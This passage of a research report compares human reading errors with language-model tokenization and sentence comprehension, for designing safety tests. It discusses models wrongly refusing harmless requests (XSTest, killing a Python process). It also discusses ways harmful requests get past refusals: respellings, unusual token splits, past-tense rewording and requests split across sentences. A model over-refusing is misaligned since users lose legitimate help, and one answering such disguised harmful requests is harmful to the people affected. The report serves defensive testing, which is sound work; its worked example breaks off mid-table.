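The slowdown partly reflects habit. Chinese is normally written without spaces between words, so its readers have to work out the boundaries. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, give a sentence that readers can interpret only from context. It can mean either that the auction of ping-pong balls is over or, with one boundary a character later, that the ping-pong bats have sold out.

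*Effects of Spacing on Sentence Reading in Chinese* found that people read individual words faster when there were spaces around them, but took almost the same time to read whole sentences with or without the spaces (3,158 and 3,159 milliseconds). The extra eye movements needed to cross a longer line may have cancelled out the gain on each word.

An earlier eye-tracking study by Bai and colleagues (2008) is closer to the problem of bad token boundaries because it also tested misplaced spaces. Chinese readers found text with spaces between words as easy to read as their usual unspaced text, even though the spacing was unfamiliar. They slowed down when the spaces grouped characters into strings that weren't words.

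### How much swapped letters cost

A message that spread online in the early 2000s cited nonexistent Cambridge University research to claim that letter order is unimportant. It was written in jumbled words that most people could read. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much jumbled letters hinder reading by tracking the eyes of 30 Durham University students as they read 80 sentences. About 40 per cent of the words had letters swapped.

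| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Fixations per sentence | Backward movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | 10.4 | 15.0% |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11.4 | 17.6% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 12.6 | 17.5% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 13.0 | 21.5% |

Swapping letters inside a word reduced reading speed by 11 per cent, at the end by 26 per cent and at the beginning by 36 per cent. Fully jumbled text would slow readers more, since most of the words here were intact. The students answered comprehension questions accurately, yet half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. Readers can evidently follow a sentence without recovering every word in it. Many don't notice the damage, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, the Cambridge institute whose staff looked into the hoax.

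Replacing letters disrupts reading much more than reordering them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced those inside a word, as in "pncblem". It tripled with dissimilar letters ("prkylem") and quadrupled when the dissimilar letters came at the beginning ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also suffered in every version except the one with similar letters inside the word. The large difference between replacing and reordering suggests that people rely on the letters themselves, even when they are in the wrong order. If readers mainly guessed words from context, both changes would affect them about equally.

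Rayner and colleagues also report from related work that swapping two neighbouring letters makes a word harder to read when the swap crosses the boundary between the word's meaningful parts. For example, "susnhine", which swaps the "n" of "sun" with the "s" of "shine", is harder to read than "sunhsine", which swaps two letters within "shine".

These results apply better to some respellings in safety tests than to others. Aswal and Jaiswal respelled "hate" as "haet", which swaps the last two letters. "Dezain" replaces letters but keeps the sound of "design", whereas the replacements in the 1975 experiment were not chosen to preserve sound. A phonetic respelling could therefore be much easier to read than would be expected from its changed letters.

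### Finding "corn" in "corner"

A tokenizer can split "corner" into corn/er, although "corner" and "corn" are unrelated in meaning. People seem to split the word the same way for a fraction of a second. The evidence comes from masked priming, in which a word (the prime) is shown too briefly for most people to notice but still affects how fast they respond to the next word (the target).

In Lupker and Spinelli (2023), in *An Examination of Models of Reading Multi-morphemic and Pseudo Multi-morphemic Words*, the prime appeared for 50 milliseconds in small letters. The target followed in capitals, and participants pressed a key to say whether it was a real English word. The researchers calculated

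priming effect = response time after an unrelated prime − response time after the related prime.

Lupker and Spinelli repeated a well-known 2004 experiment by Rastle, Davis and New, with 124 participants instead of 62 and 36 targets of each kind instead of 50. Participants took 705 milliseconds on average to recognise targets such as "CORN" after an unrelated word and 678 milliseconds after a word such as "corner", a priming effect of 27 milliseconds.

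| Prime and target | How the prime divides | Rastle and colleagues | Lupker and Spinelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| walker, WALK | Real stem and real ending | 27 ms | 27 ms |
| corner, CORN | Looks like a stem and an ending | 22 ms | 27 ms |
| brothel, BROTH | Contains a word, but "-el" is not an ending | 4 ms | 11 ms |

"Brothel" contains all of "broth", just as "corner" contains all of "corn", so shared letters can't explain why "corner" has a larger effect. The difference seems to be that "-er" is a common English ending. "Brother" belongs with "corner" because it looks like "broth" plus "-er". Many psychologists conclude that readers split off anything that looks like an ending before checking whether the split makes sense.

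Some of the supposedly unrelated pairs in the 2004 experiment have related meanings, such as "archer" and "arch", and critics argue that these pairs produced the effect. A later study controlled for similarity of meaning and found the same pattern. Researchers also disagree about whether real endings have a larger effect than false ones. A 2008 review found almost no difference when the prime appeared for less than 60 milliseconds, but several later experiments found one.

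Lupker and Spinelli then used a more sensitive method, which briefly shows the target before the prime, as in "walk", "walker", "WALK". With this method, real and false endings had clearly different effects. No existing theory easily explained the results, though the researchers still thought that an early split fitted them best. It is fairly certain that "corner" briefly activates "corn", but less certain that the brain treats "corner" and "walker" alike even at this early stage.

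The wrong part doesn't stay active for long. When the prime "corner" is on screen long enough for people to see it, it no longer speeds up their response to "CORN". Knowing the longer word also seems to help readers suppress the shorter one inside it. Lupker and Spinelli note that invented words such as "brothic" speed up responses to "BROTH", whereas the real word "brothel" has little or no effect.

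Language models don't always recover in this way. Llama 2, for example, treated the d in advance/d as the start of "draft". A misleading part of a word changed the readers' decision time by less than 30 milliseconds, out of about 700, but it changed what the model produced next. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because "corner" is an ordinary word in its usual form, while advance/d is a sequence that would rarely have appeared in the model's training data.

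### How infants find words in speech

Speech has no reliable equivalent of the spaces between written words. Speakers run words together, and pauses often fall mid-phrase or not at all, so infants have to discover where words begin before they know any. In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether infants could do this from statistics alone.

They played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech made from four invented three-syllable words in random order. A short stretch ran "bidakupadotigolabubidaku", in a flat voice without pauses or stress. The only clue to the boundaries was the transitional probability from one syllable to the next:

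P(Y after X) = frequency of XY / frequency of X.

The probability of the next syllable was always 1 inside a word. For example, "da" always followed "bi". At the end of a word, the probability was about 0.33, because any of the three other words could come next.

The infants then heard single items, each repeated for as long as they kept looking towards a blinking light, up to 15 seconds. On average, they listened for 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in a new order. Infants often attend longer to something new, so the difference suggests that they recognised the words.

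The infants may have listened longer to the new sequences only because they had never heard them before. A second experiment, with another 24 infants, therefore used sequences that occurred in the stream but crossed a word boundary, as "kupado" would in the example above. These infants also listened longer to those sequences (7.60 seconds) than to the words (6.77 seconds).

The infants in the second experiment could have been counting whole sequences, because with four words in random order, each word occurs about three times as often as any particular sequence that crosses a word boundary. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, found that infants used transitional probability.

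BPE also relies on statistics alone, but it merges the pair with the highest total count, regardless of how often the first symbol appears with other symbols. In Hugging Face's five-word example, it merges "u" and "g" first, although "g" follows only 20 of the 36 occurrences of "u" (56 per cent), while "u" follows every "h". A learner that used transitional probability would treat "h" and "u" as the closer pair. Two learners that use only statistics can therefore find different units in the same text.

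The infants also had fewer cues than they would at home, where real speech comes with rhythm, intonation and a visible situation. People can keep revising where they think words begin as they learn what the words mean. But the tokenizer's merges stay fixed once the developers have finished it, so the model has to compensate for any bad boundaries.

### Matching a model's tokens to human reading times

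Many psychologists already use language models to predict how long people will look at a word. They rely on surprisal, which is high when a word is unexpected:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding text).

A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5 bits. If the model's probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, words with higher surprisal should take longer to read, and many studies have found that they do.

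Eye trackers record how long readers look at stretches of characters, whereas language models give probabilities for tokens. When a word consists of whole tokens, researchers can add up the tokens' surprisals to get the surprisal of the word. This doesn't work for a stretch that ends in the middle of a token, as the first three letters of a word can. Readers often see those letters before they look at the word directly, and may use them to decide whether to skip it.

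*On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues, 2024) proposes converting the model's token probabilities into character probabilities first. In principle, this means adding up the probabilities of every token sequence that spells the characters. Suppose the next word may be "garden" and the model uses the invented vocabulary from the start of the report. It gives the token gar a probability of 0.20, gard 0.04, and the sequences that spell "gar" in smaller pieces 0.01 altogether. The probability that the text continues with the letters "gar" is then 0.25, a surprisal of 2 bits. Counting only the token gar would give 2.32 bits. Real vocabularies allow too many sequences to add them all up, so the researchers use an approximation.

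They tested the method on four collections of eye-tracking data. The surprisal of the whole word was rarely the best predictor. In CELER, the surprisal of a word's first three characters was a significantly better predictor of whether readers would skip the word. In UCL, including part of the following word in the measure improved predictions of reading time.

Most BPE tokenizers attach a space to the start of the next token, so the probability a model assigns to gar/den does not yet distinguish "garden" from "gardener". Oh and Schuler (2024) and Pimentel and Meister (2024) therefore argued that a word's surprisal should include the space after it. Oh and Schuler also noted that in experiments where people press a key to reveal each word, the reader knows that a space must follow.

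Giulianelli and colleagues reply that the reader knows just as well that a space came before. Traditional eye-tracking studies also count the preceding space as part of the word, because people tend to look slightly left of the word's centre. Some newer datasets split the space on the screen equally between the words on either side, but a single space character in a text can't be split. For those datasets, Giulianelli and colleagues would test which choice best predicts reading.

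Kiegeland and colleagues object to any rule that finds words by looking for boundary characters. A comma usually ends a phrase, but in 1,000 it is part of the number. The word "don't" has no obvious division either. GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into don/'t, while a standard scheme in linguistics splits it into do/n't. They advise researchers to choose the units that suit their question and then convert the model's probabilities to those units, whichever tokenizer the model uses.

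That is good advice for studying human reading, but it would hide what a segmentation test is looking for. With T(x) again standing for all the token sequences that spell a text x, the converted probability is

p(x) = Σ p(t), for all t in T(x).

This sum includes both gar/den and gard/en and gives a single number for "garden", so it can't show that the model refuses a request with one split and answers it with the other. A tester needs character probabilities to compare a model with readers, but needs separate results for each token sequence to find out whether the tokenizer caused a failure.

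### Giving people and models the same damaged text

The human results can't be compared directly with the model results from earlier sections. Rayner and colleagues measured reading speed, while Kaplan and colleagues measured how often Llama 2 recovered a whole word internally, and there is no way to convert one measure into the other. A fair comparison would give people and models the same damaged sentences and ask both the same questions about them.

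Even then, testers would learn more from the order of difficulty than from the size of the effects. These are three misspellings of "garden", with the loss of speed that Rayner and colleagues found for each kind of swap and the tokens that the invented merge table produces:

| Misspelling | Loss of reading speed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| gadren (inside) | 11% | g/a/d/r/en (5) |
| gardne (end) | 26% | gard/n/e (3) |
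| agrden (beginning) | 36% | a/g/r/den (4) |

The misspelling "gadren" should be the easiest for people to read, but it breaks into the most tokens. If a model did worst on words like "gadren", fragmentation would be a good explanation. If it did worst on words like "agrden", as people do, the position of the damaged letters would matter more than the number of tokens. One word is not enough to choose between these explanations, and real tokenizers will produce different splits from the ones here, but a tester can collect many words for which the two explanations predict different orders of difficulty.

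The comparison with human readers works only for respellings. A reader can see that "gadren" has the same six letters as "garden". The model receives five token identifiers for "gadren", none of which appears in gar/den, so it can connect the two spellings only through what it has learned about how tokens are spelled. Unusual segmentations of unchanged text have no human counterpart, because gar/den and gard/en both appear on the page as "garden". Misplaced spaces are the closest equivalent, but they change what the reader sees.

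The participants in most of these experiments were also university students reading their own language, and none of them had to decide whether to help with a harmful request. Their reading speed doesn't show how well they would judge one. Testers who want a human baseline for refusal would have to show respelled requests to people who haven't seen the originals, then ask what each one means and whether an assistant should answer it. The first question is worth asking in any respelling test, because half of the Durham students missed a few words despite answering the comprehension questions well, and whoever wrote the respelling already knows what it is supposed to say.

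## How people and models misjudge sentences made of ordinary words

Readers also misunderstand sentences in which every word is correctly spelled and spaced. They recognise the words but put them together wrongly, and language models make similar mistakes. The human errors are worth examining in some detail because psychologists have found ways to tell whether a reader failed to build the right meaning or made a reasonable guess about what someone meant.

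### A garden-path sentence, step by step

The beginning of a garden-path sentence leads readers to expect a structure that the rest of the sentence rules out. *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension* (Frazier and Rayner, 1982) gives this example: "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him."

| Words read | What the reader makes of them |
|---|---|
| Since Jay always jogs | A clause that could end here, because "jog" doesn't need an object |
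| a mile | The object of "jogs", so Jay jogs a mile |
| seems | A verb without a subject, because "a mile" already belongs to "jogs" |
| like a short distance to him | "A mile" has to become the subject of "seems", which leaves "jogs" without an object |

Frazier and Rayner attribute the second step to late closure, readers' preference for attaching new words to the clause they are already reading whenever the grammar allows it. This preference causes no misreading if the sentence continues "a mile this seems like a short distance", because "this" is the subject of "seems".

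The researchers tracked the eye movements of 16 students as they read both kinds of sentence without commas. They also varied the length of the ambiguous phrase ("a mile" or "a mile and a half"). The table shows the time per letter that readers spent on the two words after that phrase, where the structure becomes clear.

| Version | First reading | Rereading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path, long phrase | 54 ms | 48 ms | 102 ms |
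| Garden path, short phrase | 41 ms | 41 ms | 82 ms |
| Ordinary, long phrase | 40 ms | 23 ms | 63 ms |
| Ordinary, short phrase | 47 ms | 22 ms | 69 ms |

When the phrase was long, readers had trouble as soon as their eyes moved past it. Their first fixation beyond the phrase lasted 301 milliseconds on average, compared with 236 for the previous fixation.

These results count against two other theories, that readers keep both structures in mind and that they wait for more information before choosing. In their simplest versions, both theories predict that the two kinds of sentence would be about equally hard. Readers also showed no sign of extra work when they first read the ambiguous phrase. They seem to have chosen one structure without noticing that there was a choice, and corrected it later.

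### Wrong readings that survive the repair

The students in Frazier and Rayner's study answered nearly all their comprehension questions correctly, but the questions could be about any part of the sentence. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) asked directly about the misreading. After "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", they asked whether Bill hunted the deer, which the sentence doesn't state.

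When 36 students read such sentences at their own pace, they wrongly answered yes 36.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.5 per cent when the sentence named something else that Bill hunted ("While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods"). On a four-point scale, the students were about as confident in these wrong answers as in the right ones.

To test whether the earlier students had never corrected their first reading of the sentence, Christianson and colleagues asked another 24 students about both halves of sentences such as "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor". Nearly 90 per cent of answers about the second half were correct, but 62.1 per cent of answers about the first half were wrong. Many students had evidently made "the steak" the subject of "fell" while still believing that Harry chewed it.

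A more serious objection is that the students were making a sensible guess. If Harry is chewing and the sentence mentions a steak, he is probably chewing the steak. This explains many of the wrong answers, because students still gave them 49.2 per cent of the time when the clauses came in the opposite order, which creates no garden path.

Christianson and colleagues got around the problem with verbs like "dress". Without an object, "Anna dressed" means that she dressed herself, so "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed" gives no reason to infer that she dressed the baby. These are the wrong answers from 16 students:

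| Verb | Garden path | Clauses reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like "dress" | 65.6% | 12.5% | 53.1 points |
| Like "hunt" | 75.0% | 49.0% | 26.0 points |

With the guess ruled out, about four fifths of the errors depended on the garden path. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, used eye tracking to test whether readers fail to build the correct structure or build it without discarding the old one. They favour the second explanation, in which the two structures compete. However, Chromy (2022) found that garden paths in Czech also increased errors on questions about readings that the grammar had never allowed, so some mistakes may come from general difficulty.

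### Understanding a sentence well enough

The lingering errors are part of the evidence for a broader theory that Ferreira and colleagues proposed in *Good enough representations in language comprehension* (2002). They argue that people often process a sentence only partly and end up with an incomplete or even wrong meaning. In *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension* (2007), Ferreira and Patson add that listeners rarely have to prove they understood every detail and usually only need to give a suitable reply.

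When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although Noah took them. "Moses" fits the biblical subject well enough that they don't notice the mistake. Most people also see nothing wrong with a question about where the authorities should bury the survivors.

These errors involve single words that suit the topic, but people also misread how words fit together. In a 2003 experiment by Ferreira, students heard sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man" and had to name whoever did the biting. A large proportion got it wrong, even though the sentence is short, clear and unambiguous. Unfamiliarity can't be the reason, because they had no trouble with "It was the man who bit the dog", a much rarer construction. Ferreira and Patson suggest that English speakers use a shortcut, taking the first noun as the one who acts and the next as the one acted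 upon. This works for the rarer construction but fails for the passive.

### Guessing what the speaker meant

A person who hears "The mother gave the candle the daughter" may decide that the speaker left out "to". Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, treat this as a rational response to a noisy channel, meaning that words can get lost or changed between speaker and listener. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*, write the theory as

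p(intended | perceived) ∝ p(intended) × p(intended → perceived).

The first factor on the right is how likely someone is to say the intended sentence, and the second is how likely that sentence is to turn into the one received.

As an invented example, suppose that a message about giving a candle to a daughter has a probability of 0.01, and that speakers drop a particular small word 1 per cent of the time. The product is 0.0001. Suppose also that a message about giving a daughter to a candle has a probability of 0.0001 but would arrive unchanged 95 per cent of the time. That product is 0.000095, so the listener should be almost evenly split between the two readings. If the sensible reading required two such errors, its product would fall to 0.000001, and the listener should take the strange sentence literally about 99 per cent of the time.

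According to MIT News' *Decoding ‘noisy’ language in daily life*, people took a sentence literally about 50 per cent of the time when one change would make it sensible, and about 97 per cent of the time when it needed two changes. "The ball kicked the girl" needs two added words to become "The ball was kicked by the girl", and people nearly always took it literally.

People were also more likely to assume that the speaker had dropped a word than added one. This makes sense statistically, because any particular addition is much less likely than any particular omission. A speaker can drop only one of the six words in a six-word sentence, but could add almost any word in the language.

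The number of added and missing words doesn't fully explain how people reinterpret sentences. Zhan and colleagues describe a later study by Poppels and Levy, which used sentences such as "The package fell from the floor to the table". Correcting that sentence word by word takes four changes, yet people often assumed the speaker meant the reverse. They seem to treat a swap of two phrases as a single error, though perhaps not when the swap crosses the main verb. Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mandarin.

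Ferreira's students often got implausible passives wrong, whereas fewer than 10 per cent of the answers in the study by Gibson and colleagues departed from the literal meaning of such sentences. Ferreira's students listened to the sentences and named the person or animal that acted, while the participants in the other study read them and answered a yes/no question. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes a continuing dispute over whether people misunderstand these sentences or understand them correctly and then answer wrongly. Similarly, a wrong answer or wrong refusal from a language model doesn't show that the model misread the sentence.

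The noisy-channel results also show that people make fewer corrections when many of the sentences they see are implausible, because they stop assuming that each one is a mistake. A human baseline test made up entirely of odd requests would therefore make people interpret sentences more literally than they normally do, so testers should mix in plenty of ordinary requests.

### Where models make the same mistakes

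*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) compares how people and a large set of language models answer the same comprehension questions about garden-path sentences. Both struggled with particular kinds of complex structure, and some models' scores correlated highly with people's. The models made similar mistakes when paraphrasing the sentences or turning them into images, so the form of the question can't be the only cause.

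Models that reason in writing before they answer seem to have difficulty with many of the same items as people. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote somewhat longer reasoning for garden-path sentences than for simpler versions. It also wrote more about the items that people more often got wrong. The correlation between the length of its reasoning and human accuracy was −0.54 for garden-path sentences and −0.60 for the simpler ones, so the length reflects difficulty in general and provides little evidence about garden paths in particular.

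Models can also favour a plausible meaning over a grammatical one. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested this with sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". In one condition, the model only had to answer a question about the sentence. In another, sums were scattered between the words and the model had to ignore them. In the hardest condition, it had to solve the sums as well. The researchers measured how much the extra work increased reliance on plausibility:

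D = (plausible − implausible, with sums to solve) − (plausible − implausible, sentence alone),

where each term is the share of correct answers.

Thirty-three people did the same tasks, but only 14 met the criteria for inclusion, too few for a statistical test. They were more accurate on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, by 2.5 points with the sentence alone and by 6.4 points when they also had to do the sums, so the gap grew by 3.9 points (D). The gap also widened for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini on most sentence types, although o3-mini and o4-mini still answered almost everything correctly. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did worse when the sums appeared, whether or not they had to solve them, so the interruption alone seems to have been enough to lower their accuracy.

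All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some models that had understood these sentence types without the sums began to judge by which meaning was more likely when the sums were added, even though the words were whole and common. The sentences were harmless, so the experiment does not show whether a long task also makes a model judge requests more by their words and less by how the words fit together. Testers could check this by placing the same request in a short message and in the middle of a demanding one.

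Models do not share every human error. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many readers until they try to say what it means. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) cites earlier work in which the probabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not show this illusion. The 2025 study could partly predict how acceptable people found such sentences, but only by combining language-model probabilities with a list of sentences the speaker might have intended and the number of changes each required. People seem to accept the sentence because they correct it towards something sensible, and a model's raw probabilities do not include that step.

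### Why surprisal underestimates human difficulty

Surprisal, the measure of how unexpected a word is, predicts reading times well in ordinary text. If prediction were all there was to reading, it should also predict how much a garden path slows people down. van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, tested this idea. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) explains their method. They first used sentences without garden paths to estimate how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds. They then applied that rate, k, to the garden paths:

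predicted slowdown = k × (surprisal in the garden path − surprisal in the clear version).

For one kind of garden path, *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports a difference in surprisal of about 4 bits under GPT-2. If each bit added 4 milliseconds of reading time (an invented rate), the model would predict a slowdown of 16 milliseconds. The model correctly predicts that people slow down, but they slow down much more than such calculations predict.

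Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, confirmed the shortfall with a much larger collection of reading times. An earlier version, *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (2023), reports that surprisal also failed to predict which kinds of garden path people find hardest, or which sentences of the same kind are harder than others. These failures are more damaging than the shortfall, because a larger value of k would increase every prediction without changing their order.

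One proposed remedy separates the surprise of an unexpected structure from the surprise of an unexpected word and gives the structure more weight. The 2022 study tried this, and its predictions were still too small. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) ignores the particular words and measures how much a reader's beliefs about the structure have to change.

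In the largest of the recent eye-tracking studies, Timkey and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 readers and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models of various designs. Surprisal came close to predicting the early effects of a garden path but did not explain the increase in rereading, so prediction seems to explain readers' initial difficulty but not how they recover from it. Frazier and Rayner's much smaller experiment fits this account. When the ambiguous phrase was long, the garden path added 14 milliseconds per letter to the first reading of the next two words and 25 to rereading.

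Surprisal is therefore a poor way for safety testers to choose sentences that people are likely to misunderstand, because a reader can find every word fairly predictable and still be wrong about who dressed whom. Testers need to ask people and models what the sentence means.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

When a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, it misjudges ordinary words in canonical tokens. *XSTest* (2023) is a set of handwritten prompts for finding this kind of mistake. According to *Refusal Tokens* (2024), it has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts that contrast with them. *CourtGuard* (2026) uses "kill a process" as an example of the safe kind. Testers need both kinds because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the unsafe prompts.

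*XSTest* is now a few years old, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that its prompts may be getting too easy for the best models. A good score could mean that a model understands such requests or that its developers trained it on similar ones. The test remains useful for finding obvious faults, particularly in small models and filters, but new prompts would better test how a current model judges meaning.

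Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a model combines words into a meaning. A crude filter could give each word a number, add the numbers and refuse if the total is above 2. If "kill" counts 3, "process" −3 and "person" 0, the filter answers a question about killing a process (0) and refuses one about killing a person (3). It gets both right without taking into account how the words are related.

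A harder test pairs the words so that each one appears in both a safe and an unsafe request:

| | a burglar | a night guard |
|---|---|---|
| How do I help … break in or keep watch? | Refuse | Answer |
| How do I stop … from doing that? | Answer | Refuse |

Let h, s, b and g be the filter's numbers for "help", "stop", "burglar" and "guard", and let t be the threshold. The rest of the wording is the same within each row, and the tester can leave it out by shortening the questions to those words. To refuse the right two requests, the filter needs h + b > t and s + g > t, so the sum of all four numbers must exceed 2t. To answer the other two, it needs s + b ≤ t and h + g ≤ t, so the same sum can't exceed 2t. No choice of numbers satisfies both conditions. A model that gets all four right must be using the combination of words, although it may have memorised a common phrase such as "stop a burglar".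 Less familiar pairs reduce that risk.

A model can also wrongly refuse a request it has understood. The easiest way to check is to ask it, in a separate conversation, whether killing a Python process hurts anyone. If it explains that a process is a running program, it can interpret the phrase correctly, and the fault lies in how it decides to refuse.

*Refusal Tokens* offers some evidence that developers can change this decision separately. It trained models to begin each reply with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. Using a different token for each category of refusal lowered refusals of the safe *XSTest* prompts by over 5 per cent and refusals of the unsafe ones by only about 0.5 per cent. The tokens label the reply and don't change how the request is segmented. Labelling replies seems unlikely to teach a model what "process" means, so the improvement probably came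 from a better-calibrated decision. Developers can also use these tokens to raise or lower the refusal rate after training.

### Familiar sentence patterns

A model can also rely on a sentence's grammatical structure. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) is about misleading correlations between syntax and subject matter. If one sentence pattern appears in training mostly in questions about geography, a model could learn to treat that pattern as a sign of geography and give a geographical answer even when the question is about something else.

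The same thing could happen with refusal. If most of the harmful examples in safety training are direct questions that begin "How do I", the model might learn that form as part of what makes a request harmful. It would then refuse the same request less often when it came as a statement or part of a description. It might also refuse harmless requests in a form it associates with attacks. LlamaGuard similarly reacted to the fictional or professional scenario around harmless questions.

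People also rely on patterns, as their errors with passives show, but they use them to work out who did what to whom. A link between a question's form and its harmfulness would give a model no information about the question's meaning. Testers can look for such a link by putting harmless content into the form of a typical harmful request and harmful content into an ordinary form. If the model refuses the harmless requests and answers the harmful ones, it is relying on form. If it answers both, it may have learned to recognize harm only in the typical form.

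### Other tenses and requests in several sentences

Changing the tense of a request keeps nearly all of its content words, as when "How do people pick locks?" becomes "How did people pick locks?" If a model refuses less often after such a change, reliance on single alarming words doesn't explain the drop well, because those words are still there. The model must have learned to refuse something narrower, such as a request for instructions to use now.

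However, a question in the past tense is more often about history, so a listener who considers the speaker's intentions should find it somewhat less suspicious. That is reasonable if the reply is also about history, but it becomes a safety failure when the reply contains usable instructions that the model would have withheld if asked in the present tense. Graders therefore have to compare what the replies enable someone to do, and testers should include harmless questions in both tenses to see whether the model answers questions about the past more freely in general.

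When a request is spread over several sentences, each may be harmless, and the harm may appear only when the reader connects them, for example by working out what "it" refers to. A filter that scores sentences one at a time would miss this, however accurately it scored each one. A chat model receives all the sentences, but it has to combine them before deciding whether to answer. To test whether it does, testers can change one harmless-looking sentence so that the whole request becomes innocent. A model that judges the complete request should refuse the original and answer the altered version. If it answers both, testers can ask it to summarise what the user wants in the harmful version. A correct summary means that the model combined the sentences and still didn't refuse.

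### Did safety training simply lack such examples?

A simpler possible explanation for all of these failures is that safety training included too few requests of each kind. A model that had never seen a harmless request containing "kill" would have had no reason to learn that such requests can be harmless. Likewise, a model trained to refuse only direct questions in the present tense might not refuse harmful requests phrased any other way, however well it understood them.

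This explanation and reliance on single words are often two descriptions of the same fault. Suppose every training example with the word "kill" is harmful. A rule that refuses whenever "kill" appears then fits those examples as well as a rule that refuses whenever someone wants to hurt a person, so training gives the model no reason to prefer the second rule. Examples where the two rules give different results would force a choice between them.

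Developers can distinguish between these explanations by testing the model on new cases. If they train it on harmless requests containing "kill" and it also stops refusing harmless requests with other alarming words, it has probably learned to use the meaning of the whole request. If it improves only on "kill", it has learned an exception for one word, and the developers will have to repeat the training for the next word.

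Comprehension questions are the other way to tell whether a reader has misunderstood a sentence. Christianson's students confidently gave the wrong answer when asked directly whether Anna dressed the baby, so they seem to have misunderstood the sentence. A model that correctly explains a request but then makes the wrong decision about it has a different problem, and more training on grammar would do little to fix it. Examples that tie refusal to the meaning the model has already worked out might help.

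## Deciding whether the tokenizer or the building of meaning is at fault

If a model refuses a request in ordinary spelling but answers a respelled version, the cause could be the new tokens, the odd spelling, or a tendency to refuse certain words regardless of what the request means. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, decoding and retokenizing the input won't help if the model answers any harmful request that contains no alarming word. A tester can partly separate the causes by running the same requests in several versions that differ as little as possible.

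Everything else has to stay fixed, including the judge and the number of replies to each request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks that used languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0 per cent by keyword matching and 2.7 per cent when a Qwen3 model graded the replies. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts alone reversed the ranking of two other attacks. Even without an attack, sampling 100 replies to each unaltered request produced an attack success rate of 100 per cent by keyword matching and 50 per cent according to the Qwen3 judge. A tester who gives the respelled version ten tries and the original only one could therefore find a spelling effect that doesn't exist.

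### The checks, in order

1. Check comprehension. Put the sensitive words into harmless questions, in every form that the test will use, and see whether the model answers correctly. If it can't read a version, missing refusals in that version say little about its safety training. If it can, it may still ignore the meaning when it decides whether to refuse.
2. Keep the text and change only its tokens. Any drop in refusal beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the segmentation, because nothing else is different. This is the only check on the list that isolates the tokenizer, and it requires access to token identifiers. It doesn't explain why the new tokens matter.
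3. Respell the same words. This measures what anyone with a text box can do, but it changes characters and tokens together.
4. Restore the spelling. Correct the respelled prompts and change nothing else. If refusal doesn't come back, the respelled set differs from the original in some other way, such as a stray space or a translated word. In Aswal and Jaiswal's printed example, some words had switched from English to Hindi, which this check would have exposed. It can't separate spelling from fragmentation, because correcting a word undoes both.
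5. Fragment equally many harmless words and leave the sensitive ones alone, adding the same number of tokens as in the second check. If refusal drops just as far, the model is reacting to strange input in general. If it hardly moves, the choice of words matters.
6. Reword the request in ordinary words with ordinary spelling. Fragmentation is a poor explanation for any drop here. The model may depend on particular words, it may have misread the new sentence, or the new wording may have made the request milder.
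7. Compare with human readers. People who haven't seen the originals read the respelled and reworded versions, say what the writer wants and judge whether an assistant should help. If they misunderstand too, the text is at least partly to blame. They can't help with the second check, because both segmentations look the same on the page. Nor does agreement between people and a model show that they reached the answer in the same way.

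### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. A tester sends 200 harmful requests to a model that has passed the comprehension check on every version. In the row for harmless words, the text is unchanged and only the tokens differ.

| Version | Refused | Refusal rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 192 | 96% | – |
| Sensitive words re-cut into other tokens | 168 | 84% | −12 points |
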